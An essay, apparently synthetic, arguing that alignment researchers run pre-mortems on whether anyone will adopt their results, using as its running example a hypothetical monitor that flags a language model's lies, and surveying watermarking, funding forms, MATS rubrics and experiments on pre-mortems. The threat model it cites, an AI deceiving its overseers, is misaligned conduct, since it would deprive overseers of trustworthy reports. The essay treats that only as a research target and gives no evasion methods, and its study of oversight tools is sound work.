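# Pre-mortems and advance red-teaming of an alignment research project's route to impact

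## What a route to impact is and what a pre-mortem does

A pre-mortem is an exercise, held before work starts, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. The standard account is *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) by the psychologist Gary Klein, who used the exercise on business and military projects. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. An alignment project can fail because its experiments don't work, but even if they do work, the project may leave AI no safer. Several people have to act on the research result before it makes an AI system safer, and they may not do so.

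Suppose four researchers spend a year building a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity and flags the answers in which the model is lying. It catches 95% of planted lies and raises few false alarms. They publish the paper and the code. Two years later, no AI company runs the monitor, no regulator has asked for anything like it, and no other research group has built on it.

The project was a technical success, meaning that it achieved its intended research result, but its route to impact failed. A route to impact is the chain of events by which a project's result is supposed to make AI safer. For the monitor, the chain might start with safety staff at a company reading the paper, trying the monitor on their own model and finding that it still works there. A manager then accepts that every answer will cost a little more. The monitor catches a lie that the company's other checks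 would have missed, and somebody with authority holds the model back or retrains it. Each event is a link in the chain and must happen for the next to happen. A theory of change is the written account of such a route and its assumptions.

Most routes depend on uptake, which means that someone outside the project acts on its result and gives something up to do so. The sacrifice matters because people can praise a result without giving up anything. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, applied a strict test of uptake when estimating the prospects of 18 AI safety proposals. It asked whether a named outside actor would take a publicly documented action that staked something of its own on the work. Passing citations and social media attention did not count. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the test required two leading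 AI companies or government safety institutes to document their use of those tools in official evaluations. FutureSearch adds that uptake is not the same as impact. For example, a company could install the monitor and ignore its flags.

The remaining term is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the project. If another group would have published an equivalent monitor three months later, the project only made the monitor available three months sooner. FutureSearch's forecasts make the same comparison for donations. For the research group Timaeus, they put the chance that two unaffiliated safety groups would use or extend its methods at 46% if a donor gave nothing and 49% if the donor covered the whole $589,000 request. These estimates are machine-made and nobody can score them until the end of 2028, but by these estimates the full donation would raise the chance of uptake by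 only three percentage points.

### Direct and indirect routes

Real cases are more complicated than the monitor example. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson spent two years on leave at OpenAI, in what was then its Superalignment team, where he devised a way to watermark text. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, by a weighted random draw. As Aaronson explains in *Theory and AI Alignment*, his scheme replaces some of that randomness with the output of a keyed pseudorandom function. The probabilities stay the same, so the text reads no worse, but anyone with the key can detect a statistical trace and conclude with more than 99.9% confidence that the text came from the model.

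OpenAI never deployed the watermark. Aaronson reports that the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor. An August 2024 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, said a text watermark had been ready at OpenAI for about a year. OpenAI said at the time that its method was highly accurate and held up well against paraphrasing, but was weaker against translation. So the method had a real technical weakness, though Aaronson's account emphasizes the worry about customers.

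So the direct route, in which a developer uses the method in its own systems, failed at OpenAI. Google DeepMind did put something very similar into its Gemini models, but kept the detection tool hard to get. Then, on August 2, 2026, the European Union began enforcing Article 50 of its AI Act, which requires providers to mark synthetic output so that machines can detect it. In an October update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI extended its marking work to text in the EU to comply, but did not name the method. According to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026), major vendors responded to the rule with statistical text watermarks, among other measures.

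On an indirect route, the result reaches AI systems through somebody else's work. The research might inform a rule, give other researchers something to build on, or train a person who later does something useful. Aaronson's scheme may have helped persuade legislators that marking text was feasible, or they might have written the same article without it. None of these accounts connects the scheme to the law. This is typical of indirect routes, because the links are harder to observe and it is harder to guess what would have happened without the research.

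The boundary between direct and indirect routes is not sharp. According to an answer in a question-and-answer thread with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, no algorithm the field develops will be deployed directly, and any effective one would probably have been developed later anyway. On this view, the algorithms are useful mainly for speeding up the next ones and giving people practice. If that is right, many projects that look direct are indirect, and the researchers running them should be able to name the later work they expect to speed up.

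Nobody seems to have counted how often a project's route to impact fails at adoption, and the closest evidence is expert opinion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report led by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them. For child safety and image-based abuse, it considers the science comparatively mature and identifies the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove.

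### Failure of execution and failure of theory

People who evaluate social programmes met this problem decades ago. Astbury and Leeuw (2010), in *Unpacking Black Boxes*, credit Edward Suchman, in his 1967 book *Evaluative Research*, as perhaps the first to insist that evaluators test how a programme is meant to work. In Suchman's model, which Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976) reproduce in *Evaluation Research*, an activity sets off a causal process, which produces the desired effect. Suchman called it programme failure if the activity does not set off the process, and theory failure if the process runs but the effect does not follow.

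A textbook chapter, *The Essence of Program Theory*, puts the distinction more simply. Either people did not do the thing right, or they did it right and it still did not work. Its example is a programme that hands out seven apples a week to improve people's health, on the theory that apples supply vitamin C. The chapter sorts the possible failures by where the chain breaks, and the monitor can go next to the apples:

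| Apples | Monitor | Diagnosis in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Never delivered | Never worked | Implementation failure |
| Delivered, not eaten | Worked, but no company ran it | Engagement failure, at the first causal link |
| Eaten, but vitamin C levels did not rise | Companies ran it, and it caught nothing their other checks missed | Theory failure, early link |
| Vitamin C rose, but health did not improve | It caught real lies, and the companies released the models anyway | Theory failure, later link |

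The second row matters most here and is the hardest to classify. On a strict reading of Suchman, the unused monitor is a programme failure, because the activity never started the causal process. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that when a programme has not moved the process it was meant to move, that is also a reason to question the theory behind the programme. The apple chapter similarly attributes uneaten apples to a bad theory of how to get people to change what they do.

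They seem to be right, at least for research. The researchers planned a monitor and a paper, and they produced both. A monitor that caught 99 lies in 100 instead of 95 would still have gone unused, because the researchers were wrong to assume that companies adopt a good monitor once somebody publishes one. Astbury and Leeuw write that a programme built on a faulty theory will not achieve its aim, however well people carry it out.

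In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, the sociologist Carol Weiss shows how many steps in a theory can fail. She breaks a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people into fifteen "micro-steps". Young people must hear of the programme, sign up and keep attending. Trainers must teach well, and the trainees must learn and then look for work. Jobs with adequate pay must exist in the trades they learned, employers must hire them, and they must stay. The staff control perhaps half of these steps, so a programme can teach excellently and still fail because employers do not hire its graduates. Weiss reports that even the best such programmes raised employment by only about 5 to 10 percent. She also notes that the sponsors may never have considered a rival theory, such as that young people lack jobs because there are few jobs.

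AI companies play much the same role for an alignment project as employers do for a training programme. But a training programme can count its graduates' jobs after two years, whereas an alignment project may be aimed at AI systems that do not exist yet. Evaluators can therefore only partly rely on their usual remedy of measuring each step as it happens, which is one reason to look for the wrong assumption beforehand.

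Some funders already ask about a project's route to impact. The US defence research agency DARPA assesses every proposed programme with eight questions devised by George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. The fourth question in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* is "Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make?" This question is useful because it is about what happens after technical success, but it encourages hopeful answers. An applicant can write that developers will gain a reliable lie detector without explaining why they would want one. In a pre-mortem, the applicant instead assumes that the research succeeded but made no difference, and explains why.

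### Klein's procedure

Klein was running the exercise well before publishing it. McDermott (2023), who joined Klein's company as a new graduate, remembers a project kickoff about twenty years earlier at which Klein described a future where the project had failed and asked the staff to say why. McDermott felt some pressure to come up with something insightful, and recalls that it got everyone talking. The 2007 version has five steps:

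1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For the next few minutes everyone writes alone, in silence, listing every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and each gives a different one. They keep going until the group has recorded every reason.
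5. After the session the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The second step relies on what psychologists call prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Klein cites a 1989 experiment as showing that this makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for outcomes, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment counted reasons without checking whether they were any good. The third step is simpler to justify, because people who write before they talk can't just follow whoever speaks first.

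Klein's most relevant example is a research project whose 90-minute kickoff meeting passed without anyone mentioning a deadline. In the pre-mortem, a senior executive suggested that the project had "failed" because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review of new products. The project manager quickly revised the plan to fit the company's decision cycle. The problem was in the route from the research to a product, which depended on the review, and not in the research itself. At least one person in the room knew about the review, but discussing the plan had not brought it up.

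In the other cases, too, the problems raised were mostly about what other people do with the work or the conditions in which they have to use it. One team was writing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would not easily fit on certain laptops used in the field. It would take hours to run on them, and users needed quick answers. The developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In a session at a very large company, an executive imagined that a billion-dollar sustainability project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired, and another participant blamed a government agency that had changed its policies.

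These success stories come from the method's inventor, and nobody can say whether the laptop problem would have come up a week later anyway, but they do show the kind of fact the exercise can bring out. The prompt "The project has failed spectacularly" doesn't specify how the project failed, so researchers will tend to list experiments that did not work, the kind of failure they know best. A pre-mortem on a route to impact therefore starts from the no-change premise, the instruction to assume that the project succeeded technically but changed no one's decisions.

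### Post-mortems, risk lists and red teams

A post-mortem takes place after a project has failed, so people can examine the real causes, whereas in a pre-mortem they can only consider plausible ones. But it comes too late to help that project. Klein makes the same point about medical post-mortems, which benefit everyone except the patient. A project like the monitor is also unlikely to get a post-mortem, because the paper came out and the method worked, so nobody thinks the project failed.

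When a team lists risks or holds an ordinary session of criticism, anyone who says what might go wrong is arguing against a plan that colleagues have invested in. In a pre-mortem, the leader announces an imagined failure and asks the team to explain it, so people who point out problems are doing as asked. Klein also claims that the exercise weakens the damn-the-torpedoes attitude of people who are overinvested in a project and makes the team quicker to notice early signs of trouble.

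A red team is a group of people asked to attack a plan before anyone carries it out. In AI the term more often refers to people who try to make a model misbehave, but here the target is the route to impact. The two exercises draw on different knowledge. A pre-mortem brings out what team members know but haven't said, like the shortcut the algorithm developers were keeping quiet about. It can't reveal a fact that none of them knows. For example, the four researchers working on the monitor may be counting on a company that, unknown to them, has a policy of refusing anything that slows its model's answers. An engineer who works there could tell them about the policy, but their own pre-mortem wouldn't reveal it.

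## What research plans and peer feedback leave unasked

The four researchers building the monitor would probably have had to explain their route to impact before they began, because training programmes and funders in AI safety routinely ask about it. Some of the questions are good, but a team can answer nearly all of them well without saying who is supposed to use the result.

### Grading a theory of change

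MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) contains the instructions and marking scheme for a plan of about two to five pages that fellows had to hand in that summer. MATS expected the writing to take five to eight hours. Each plan starts from a threat model, which is an account of how advanced AI could do serious harm, and graders mark it out of 100:

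| Part of the plan | Points | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | Whether the work is important, tractable and neglected |
| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable mechanism, key assumptions, failure modes with a plan to mitigate them, dangers of misuse, clear reasoning |
| Activities and outputs | 40 | Specific, achievable tasks with dates, and outputs such as a paper, post or talk |

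The theory of change counts for as much as the work itself, so fellows have good reason to take it seriously. Still, a fair grader could give the monitor plan 90 points even though it doesn't mention a single company. Its threat model is a capable AI deceiving the people who oversee it, and its mechanism is a monitor that exposes the lies. The key assumption is that lying leaves a trace in the model's internal activity. The monitor might fail on larger models or raise too many false alarms, so the team will test it on several sizes of model. They will release the paper and code by December.

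The wording makes it easy to overlook adoption. Graders check whether the plan explains how the "proposed research activities are expected to impact the threat model", which leaves out the people who must act on the research before it can affect the risk. The failure modes they look for are also those of the research activities. A thoughtful fellow might list adoption among the key assumptions, and a thoughtful grader would reward it, but neither is required to consider it.

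Neglectedness is the closest thing to a question about the counterfactual, but a fellow can show that few people work on lie detection without asking whether one of them is about to publish an equivalent monitor.

MATS has since changed the plan. MATS says fellows in summer 2025 still had to write up a threat model and a theory of change. The next cohort's plans had a new rubric. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned 2026 MATS analysis, calls that rubric the most ambitious in scope. MATS may therefore have closed some of these gaps.

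### Asking applicants how they might fail

Manifund is a website where people publicly post funding proposals and donors pledge money to them. Its application form includes the question "What are the most likely causes and outcomes if this project fails?" This is close to a pre-mortem question, but applicants decide for themselves what counts as failure, and their definitions vary widely.

Forethought, a non-profit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, gives one of the better answers to the question of why its own work might fail. It lists four likely causes: mistakes in research or in choosing what to research, good ideas that nobody acts on, trouble attracting talent, and being too slow to matter if very advanced AI arrives extremely soon. The second and fourth are failures of the route to impact and could happen even if every paper were excellent.

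Forethought answers the second problem in one sentence, saying that it has an "impact function" to prevent this. Elsewhere the proposal describes that work, which includes developing policy proposals and running fellowships, but it doesn't explain why people with the power to act might decline to. For example, Forethought studies how someone might use AI to seize power, and wants AI companies to audit their models for secret loyalties. A donor reading the proposal can't tell whether Forethought knows which company would refuse, or what that company would be protecting.

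In *Evitable*, Krueger asks for money for a public campaign against the race to build superintelligence. It isn't a research project, but its answer about failure is unusually long and separates low impact from harm. Krueger says briefly that the campaign would have little impact if it got little attention, and offers three ways to reduce that risk. The discussion of harm is longer, with two detailed scenarios and eight precautions. But attention is only the first step in the campaign's route to impact. Many voters could hear the message, agree with it and still vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

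Other applicants define failure by what they produce. Lawrence Chan's *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment* is a request for about $30,000 to fund three months of independent work on neglected topics, beginning with adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. Chan would consider the project a failure if it didn't produce at least two literature reviews, a blog post and a toy problem with preliminary results. The main worry is that Chan, like many independent researchers, will get little done.

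In a later update, Chan reports that many of the chosen areas had become much more mainstream. One group had published on the same kind of adversarial training, another had finished a related study, and people at Anthropic and other companies were putting substantial time and money into the area. Chan switched to the theory of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and completed two projects there. Switching was probably right. But Chan could have kept to the chosen areas, written the reviews and met the original definition of success while other people did much the same work.

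Farr, in *[Retroactive] Funding for developing new "substrate-flexible risk" threat model*, gives the thinnest answer to the failure question. Farr asks for $21,840 for roughly a year of part-time work already done, and the answer begins, "The project has so far been a success." As evidence, Farr cites acceptance at conferences and a place in the curriculum of BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety.

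It is admittedly odd to ask how a finished project might fail, and the paper's place in the curriculum may count as a small piece of uptake, because BlueDot could have given the space to another reading. But Farr's stated aim was to influence the attitudes and tastes of empirical researchers, and none of the evidence is about a researcher who now works on something different. The no-change premise would have suited this project. Farr could have imagined that in two years the paper is still on the reading list but interpretability researchers are doing exactly what they did before, and asked why.

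Applicants also have a reason not to volunteer such things. They are writing in public to people who may fund them, and an applicant who lists five reasons why companies might ignore a monitor could look like a worse bet than one who lists none. MATS intends its research plan to double as the basis for a grant proposal, and wants fellows to learn to explain the importance of their work "persuasively and tactfully" to funders, which is hard to do while discussing the chance that nobody will care about it.

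It isn't clear that donors punish candour. With about a month left, Krueger's proposal, which gave a long answer, had $5,182 in pledges towards a goal of $1.5 million, and Farr's, which gave a short one, had none. The two proposals have little in common, so the comparison proves nothing either way.

### A questionnaire about catastrophic risk

The most searching of the documents is a questionnaire for authors. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose that researchers fill in an "x-risk sheet" about their own paper. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The sheet has 15 questions. Authors write a few sentences on how the work should reduce risk, and then tick a box for each warning sign that applies. Four of the boxes are about whether the work will have a lasting effect:

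| Box | An author ticks it if | Why it matters, according to Hendrycks and Mazeika |
|---|---|---|
| Result fragility | The findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, nobody has shown them on leading models or tasks, or they depend heavily on technical settings | Fragile results are less likely to influence how people build AI |
| Problem difficulty | It is implausible that any practical system could ever do the task much better than humans | It bears on whether a future human-level AI would make the work obsolete |
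| Human unreliability | The method depends strongly on hand-built features, expert supervision or reliable people | A system that depends on human reliability is unreliable |
| Competitive pressures | The method trades off strongly against intelligence, other capabilities or economic value | Developers probably won't use it unless regulations require it |

The last box comes closest to covering why a company would turn the work down. The monitor's developers might have to tick it, because running the monitor adds a little to the cost of every answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika tick it themselves on a sample sheet for adversarial training, and note that most image classifiers in real use don't use the method. So an author who answers honestly can find the reason a company would turn the work down.

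But "trades off strongly" is a matter of degree, and the monitor's authors could just as honestly leave the box empty because the cost per answer is small. A company might also refuse the monitor for a reason unrelated to cost that none of the four boxes covers, such as that a record of its model's lies would be awkward in court.

The problem-difficulty box is also narrower than Hendrycks and Mazeika's description of it as a question about counterfactual impact, because it covers only what a future AI could do. Filling it in would not have shown Chan that other research groups were about to publish.

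One of their completed sheets is for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, an earlier paper of their own. The paper offers 25 text-based adventure games in which the actions carry moral labels, so that researchers can measure how badly an AI agent behaves, and a method for making it behave better. In condensed form, the main written answers are:

| Question | Answer on the sheet |
|---|---|
| How should the work reduce existential risk? | Later researchers can measure and improve moral behaviour, and can build on the idea of an artificial conscience |
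| What does it affect directly? | The danger that an AI pursues a badly specified goal; also deliberate misuse, "but safeguards could be removed" |
| What does it affect indirectly? | Test requirements, standards, safety culture, and how easily researchers can make progress on the problem |
| What is at stake? | An AI in charge of critical systems could do massive harm through ignorance of basic human values |
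| Does it help safety more than general capabilities? | Yes, because similar games already existed and the new part is the moral labels |

The sheet is thoughtful, and the authors even object that their own games offer few opportunities to seek power, the behaviour that many people in the field worry about most. But the answers about the route to impact are incomplete. For the games to become a test requirement, a regulator or company has to choose them over other tests and make somebody pass them, and the sheet doesn't name one that might. A pre-mortem would start with the possibility that people remove the safeguards, because then the project could work and still change nothing. The sheet gives this possibility five words.

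Hendrycks and Mazeika don't make authors trace a chain of events because, they argue, accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes and feedback loops. In their view, insisting on a direct link between a piece of research and a particular failure undervalues work that improves safety diffusely, for example by making safety features cheaper or changing the habits of the field. This is a fair warning against demanding a single chain from every project, but authors should still name the people their work might influence. If a paper improves safety culture, it does so by changing how some people behave, and its authors should be able to guess who those people are.

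The sheet also has a "Red Teaming" question, where authors must describe a way the work could speed up general AI capabilities or bring catastrophe closer. They criticise their own project only by imagining that it does harm. The proposal template of AI Safety Camp, which organises projects for small teams, has the same focus on harm. Applicants explain how a successful project would reduce risk, and what would have to be true of AI and human society for that to work. They also give a backup plan in case something goes wrong along the way. A separate part covers downsides, where the organisers explain that if the worst realistic result is that you do nothing, "then you don't have downside risks".

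A project that goes to plan and achieves nothing fits under neither heading, because it needs no backup plan and, by that sensible definition of harm, hurts nobody. It still uses up a year of four people's work, which they could have put into something else.

### Why planners stop at their own tasks

Research plans leave out decisions by managers at AI companies partly because a plan lists the team's own tasks, each with a date and somebody responsible for it, and a manager's decision has neither. Weiss's job-training staff could not schedule an employer's decision to hire, either. MATS's last 40 points arguably make this worse, because graders reward activities that are specific, achievable within the programme and tied to a timeline. "A company runs the monitor on its own model" is specific, but a fellow could not honestly promise it by the end of the summer, so the sensible way to score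 well is to leave it out.

Psychologists have also found that people expect their own projects to go smoothly even when similar projects have overrun, a habit Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the "planning fallacy". In the best-known test, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average, and 49 when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could. They actually took about 56.

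The authors argue that people making a forecast picture the steps of the task in front of them and rarely consult their memory of earlier tasks. People tend to picture those steps going well. The experiment tested students' predictions about deadlines for their own work, so applying it to the decisions of strangers at a company is a stretch, though it seems a plausible one. To imagine a company adopting the monitor, the researchers need some story about who reads the paper and what happens next, and the easiest story to tell is one in which everyone acts reasonably.

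The students' worst-case estimates are more worrying, because the average result was worse than the average worst case even though the students were trying to be pessimistic. A research team could easily make the same mistake when filling in a "failure modes" box, listing mild failures such as a delay or a weaker result than they hoped for. The no-change premise at least prevents this by fixing how bad the outcome is.

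People seem quite able to think past the end of a project when they imagine the worst. *Can imagining the worst help us succeed?*, published by Living with Machines, a British project that applied data science to historical records, lists fears the project's members raised in a pre-mortem. Several are about use, including that the outputs "will not be used by those they are meant for", that the tools will be too complex or painfully slow for actual historical research, that somebody else will do the same work first, and that no one will use any of the outputs. These are a team's worries, not findings about what happened, but its members evidently knew that a working tool could go unused.

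### What mentors and reviewers look at

Other researchers catch a lot that the authors miss, but most of it concerns the research itself rather than its route to impact.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks reviewers to judge papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. Significance includes whether other researchers or practitioners are likely to use the ideas or build on them, but reviewers, who are usually researchers themselves, have to guess this from the paper. They can check a proof or spot a missing baseline by reading it, but they can't find out that way whether a company would pay for a monitor.

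Highly cited papers seem to have much the same gap. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) annotated 100 highly cited papers from the 2008–2009 and 2018–2019 editions of the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Only 15% justified how the project connected to a societal need, and 1% discussed its potential for harm. Authors far more often appealed to performance, generality, efficiency and novelty. The sample is old, and alignment papers today nearly always mention some danger in the introduction. But naming a danger is the easy part, as the MATS rubric shows, and a paper can become very highly cited without any account of who will use it for what.

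Funders often look at the person. Several donors commented on Chan's proposal before it was funded. Evan Hubinger liked Chan's track record and found the ideas exciting, but his main reservation was that independent alignment work without a mentor has often gone badly. Neel Nanda trusted Chan's judgement. Marcus Abramovitch was impressed by Chan and by the reasoning behind the project, and provided the remaining funding. Nobody in the thread asked who would use the literature reviews, or whether another group was about to do the same work. It is reasonable for funders to rely on their judgement of the person when an experienced researcher proposes an open-ended exploration, and Chan did adapt when the field changed. This works less well for a project like the monitor, whose value depends on one particular kind of customer.

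The MATS data show roughly how much mentors and plan graders disagree about the same fellows. The 2026 analysis compared fellows' research-plan scores with their mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts of 72, 98 and 86 fellows. The rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations with later publications were close to zero, between −0.04 and 0.08.

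The plans are not necessarily useless, because the analysis also suggests that graders and mentors may be measuring different things, which seems likely. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* says that mentors rate domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. None of these is about the project's route to impact. Mentors may not even be rating four things, as MATS (2026) reports that a single factor, something like overall quality, accounts for 60–70% of the variation. To learn whether a good theory of change is worth anything, someone would have to compare the scores with uptake, and nobody seems to have done so.

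Publications are easy to count. In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension phase, MATS reports under "research success" that 75% of scholars published results as a paper, a forum post or code, and the monitor would count toward that figure.

Even a reviewer who wants to discuss impact may not see the problem, because reviewers often share the author's assumptions. The natural reviewer for a paper on reading a model's internal activity is someone who does the same work. If companies turn out not to want such tools, that is bad news for both researchers, and neither has much reason to bring it up. Farr's project tried to counter this by exposing interpretability researchers' unstated assumptions about their own theory of change.

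The field may also have too few people who know much about adoption. Dickens surveyed 34 areas and 77 organisations for the think tank Rethink Priorities, and argues that technical and policy research reduce risk only when governments and AI companies adopt what the researchers recommend. Dickens also finds that advocacy focused on implementation is neglected. If so, a typical reviewer has never tried and failed to get a safety method into a product.

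### Whether a better form would be enough

A sceptic could reply that none of this calls for a new exercise. Forethought wrote in an ordinary application form that people might not act on its ideas. AI Safety Camp already asks which assumptions about society a project depends on. Some mentors go further. One in MATS's *Founding and Field Building* offers to work with fellows to "pressure-test" a project's theory of change and settle on a concrete project within the first two weeks. An hour with a blunt mentor who has worked at an AI company might well be more useful than a pre-mortem among four people who haven't.

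Funders can ask good questions too. Levine (2019) published a list of questions that programme officers at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used when considering a grant. They asked what need the project would meet and, more unusually, who was best placed to judge that need. For the monitor, that is surely somebody at a company that might run it, and a funder could call them before spending anything.

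The sceptic is largely right that the wording of the question matters more than the format. A team that answered the right questions frankly on paper would have done most of a pre-mortem. But it is hard to be frank on a form that will be used to judge you. Forms usually go to someone who awards funding or places, and a mentor's rating can decide whether a fellow stays on. A pre-mortem has no such reader, at least if the team holds it before applying and keeps the notes to itself.

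Whatever the format, five questions remain that the main documents either omit or only touch on:

| Question | MATS plan, 2024 | Manifund form | X-risk sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who outside the project has to act first? | No | No | No |
| What would they give up by acting? | No | No | Partly, under competitive pressures |
| If the research works and nobody's decisions change, what is the likeliest reason? | No | Only if the applicant defines failure that way | No |
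| Who would produce something equivalent without the project, and how soon? | Partly, under neglectedness | No | No |
| What would show early on that a link after publication is failing? | No | No | No |

The third question is the hardest to answer in an application, because applicants have to argue against their own proposal while asking for money. The first is much easier. To answer it, the monitor's developers would have had to name a company, and one of them could then have emailed someone who worked there.

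## What experiments on pre-mortems found

A pre-mortem lets a team answer those questions without anyone grading the answers. Few experiments have tested whether imagining failure improves the answers. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, describes five studies as the bulk of the research since Klein's article, although a Google search for the technique returned 278,000 results at the time.

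Researchers have measured four different outcomes, which people who recommend pre-mortems tend not to distinguish. After a pre-mortem, the four researchers with the lie-detecting monitor might list more reasons for failure, say thirteen instead of ten. Their list might be better because it includes the reason that would have made the project fail. They might become less confident, and put the chance that a company runs the monitor at 20% instead of 40%. Or the project itself might go better, so that a company runs the monitor. A team can get one of these outcomes without the others, since it might add three weak reasons to its list, or find the right reason but not change its plan.

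### More reasons

The 30% figure that Klein quotes comes from *Back to the Future* (1989) by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Nobody checked whether the reasons were correct, so the experiment doesn't support the word "correctly" in Klein's article.

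The mistake has spread, probably because practitioners read Klein's two pages and not the psychology paper behind them. EFCOG, a group of contractors who run US Department of Energy sites, writes in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* that studies have shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. It attaches Klein's article as its source.

How to run the exercise depends on whether the extra reasons come from the certainty or from the imagined jump forward in time. Collins describes the contrast as one of certainty, between an event that has definitely occurred and one that may occur. If that is right, the leader of the monitor project should say that the monitor changed nothing, not that it might change nothing. The date of the imaginary failure probably matters less.

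Later experiments compared the pre-mortem with other ways of thinking about failure and found a less consistent advantage. At Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a pre-mortem or by considering the worst case. The number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the methods. A second experiment compared the same methods on a complex plan that was unfamiliar to its 82 participants, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. An alignment researcher's plan for getting a company to adopt something is usually more like the unfamiliar plan. In both experiments the two methods also produced different kinds of reasons, so the wording of the prompt seems to affect what people think about as well as how much they write.

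Pre-mortems easily produce long lists of risks. The contractors' paper covers 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility. They identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, and the average session took about three hours. Project staff later graded the risks for 19 of the projects and rated 81% of those from the pre-mortems as moderate or low.

EFCOG also traced the sources of the 425 risks on the projects' official registers. The pre-mortems produced 74% of them, and staff found the other 26% later by going through each project activity by activity. The contractors count the 74% as a success, but any method used first will pick up the obvious risks. The 26% is more informative, because whole project teams, sometimes with an invited outsider, had spent hours thinking only about failure and still missed a quarter of the eventual list. The late risks were about as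 likely to be serious as the early ones. EFCOG suggests that staff may have known more by the time of the later review, or that checklists helped them. Either would be a reason for a research team to hold more than one session.

### Better reasons

Two experiments tested quality, and the pre-mortem did well in both. *Impact of the type of audit team discussions on auditors' generation* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) reports an experiment with 111 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm. According to Dickinson, auditors who held a pre-mortem came up with more and better fraud risks than those who brainstormed.

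The more elaborate experiment is *How to Catch a Black Swan*, by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016). They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. Every team received the same plan to add a proximity fuse, which goes off near a target, to a torpedo that had a contact fuse, which goes off on impact. Each team learned either the pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming and then had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

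A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams produced significantly more quality risks and made better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real case in which the planners had missed some potentially catastrophic risks, and Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams were more successful at identifying these risks.

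That is probably the best evidence in favour of the exercise, because the researchers could check ideas against the torpedo's documented problems rather than rely on a panel's opinion of whether they were plausible.

These results call for caution, however, because the 101 participants worked in teams, which leaves only about 17 to 25 independent attempts. Brainstorming is also a weak comparison. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem* cites an earlier pooled analysis in which people who brainstormed in groups produced fewer unique ideas than people who did so individually. In Klein's procedure, everyone writes alone before anybody speaks. If the torpedo teams followed it, some of their advantage may have come from writing alone first rather than from imagining failure. A fairer test would have both groups write alone before any discussion.

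The reasons also have to be about the right part of the plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams with 68 members in total, each early in a year-long project to make a game. The teams found an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways of dealing with them. Most of the reasons were about carrying out the design, communicating within the team, and games that were too complex, with too many levels or too much branching. The main themes did not include whether anyone would want to play the finished game. Alignment researchers asked only to imagine that their project had failed would very likely produce a similar list, mostly about failed experiments and poor communication within the team.

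### Blaming outside causes

The largest set of studies found a side effect. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all. Participants made a prediction or set themselves a goal, and most then had to give at least two reasons for an outcome:

| Task | Participants |
|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoffs | 937 |
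| Predicting fantasy football | 708 |
| Reaching a personal health goal | 615 |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 |

Some participants explained an imagined failure, as in a pre-mortem. Others explained an imagined success, an outcome the researchers did not specify as good or bad, or nothing. Participants could then try to improve their result, for example by looking up more information or changing their prediction.

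People who imagined failure blamed it more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this self-serving attribution, the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure.

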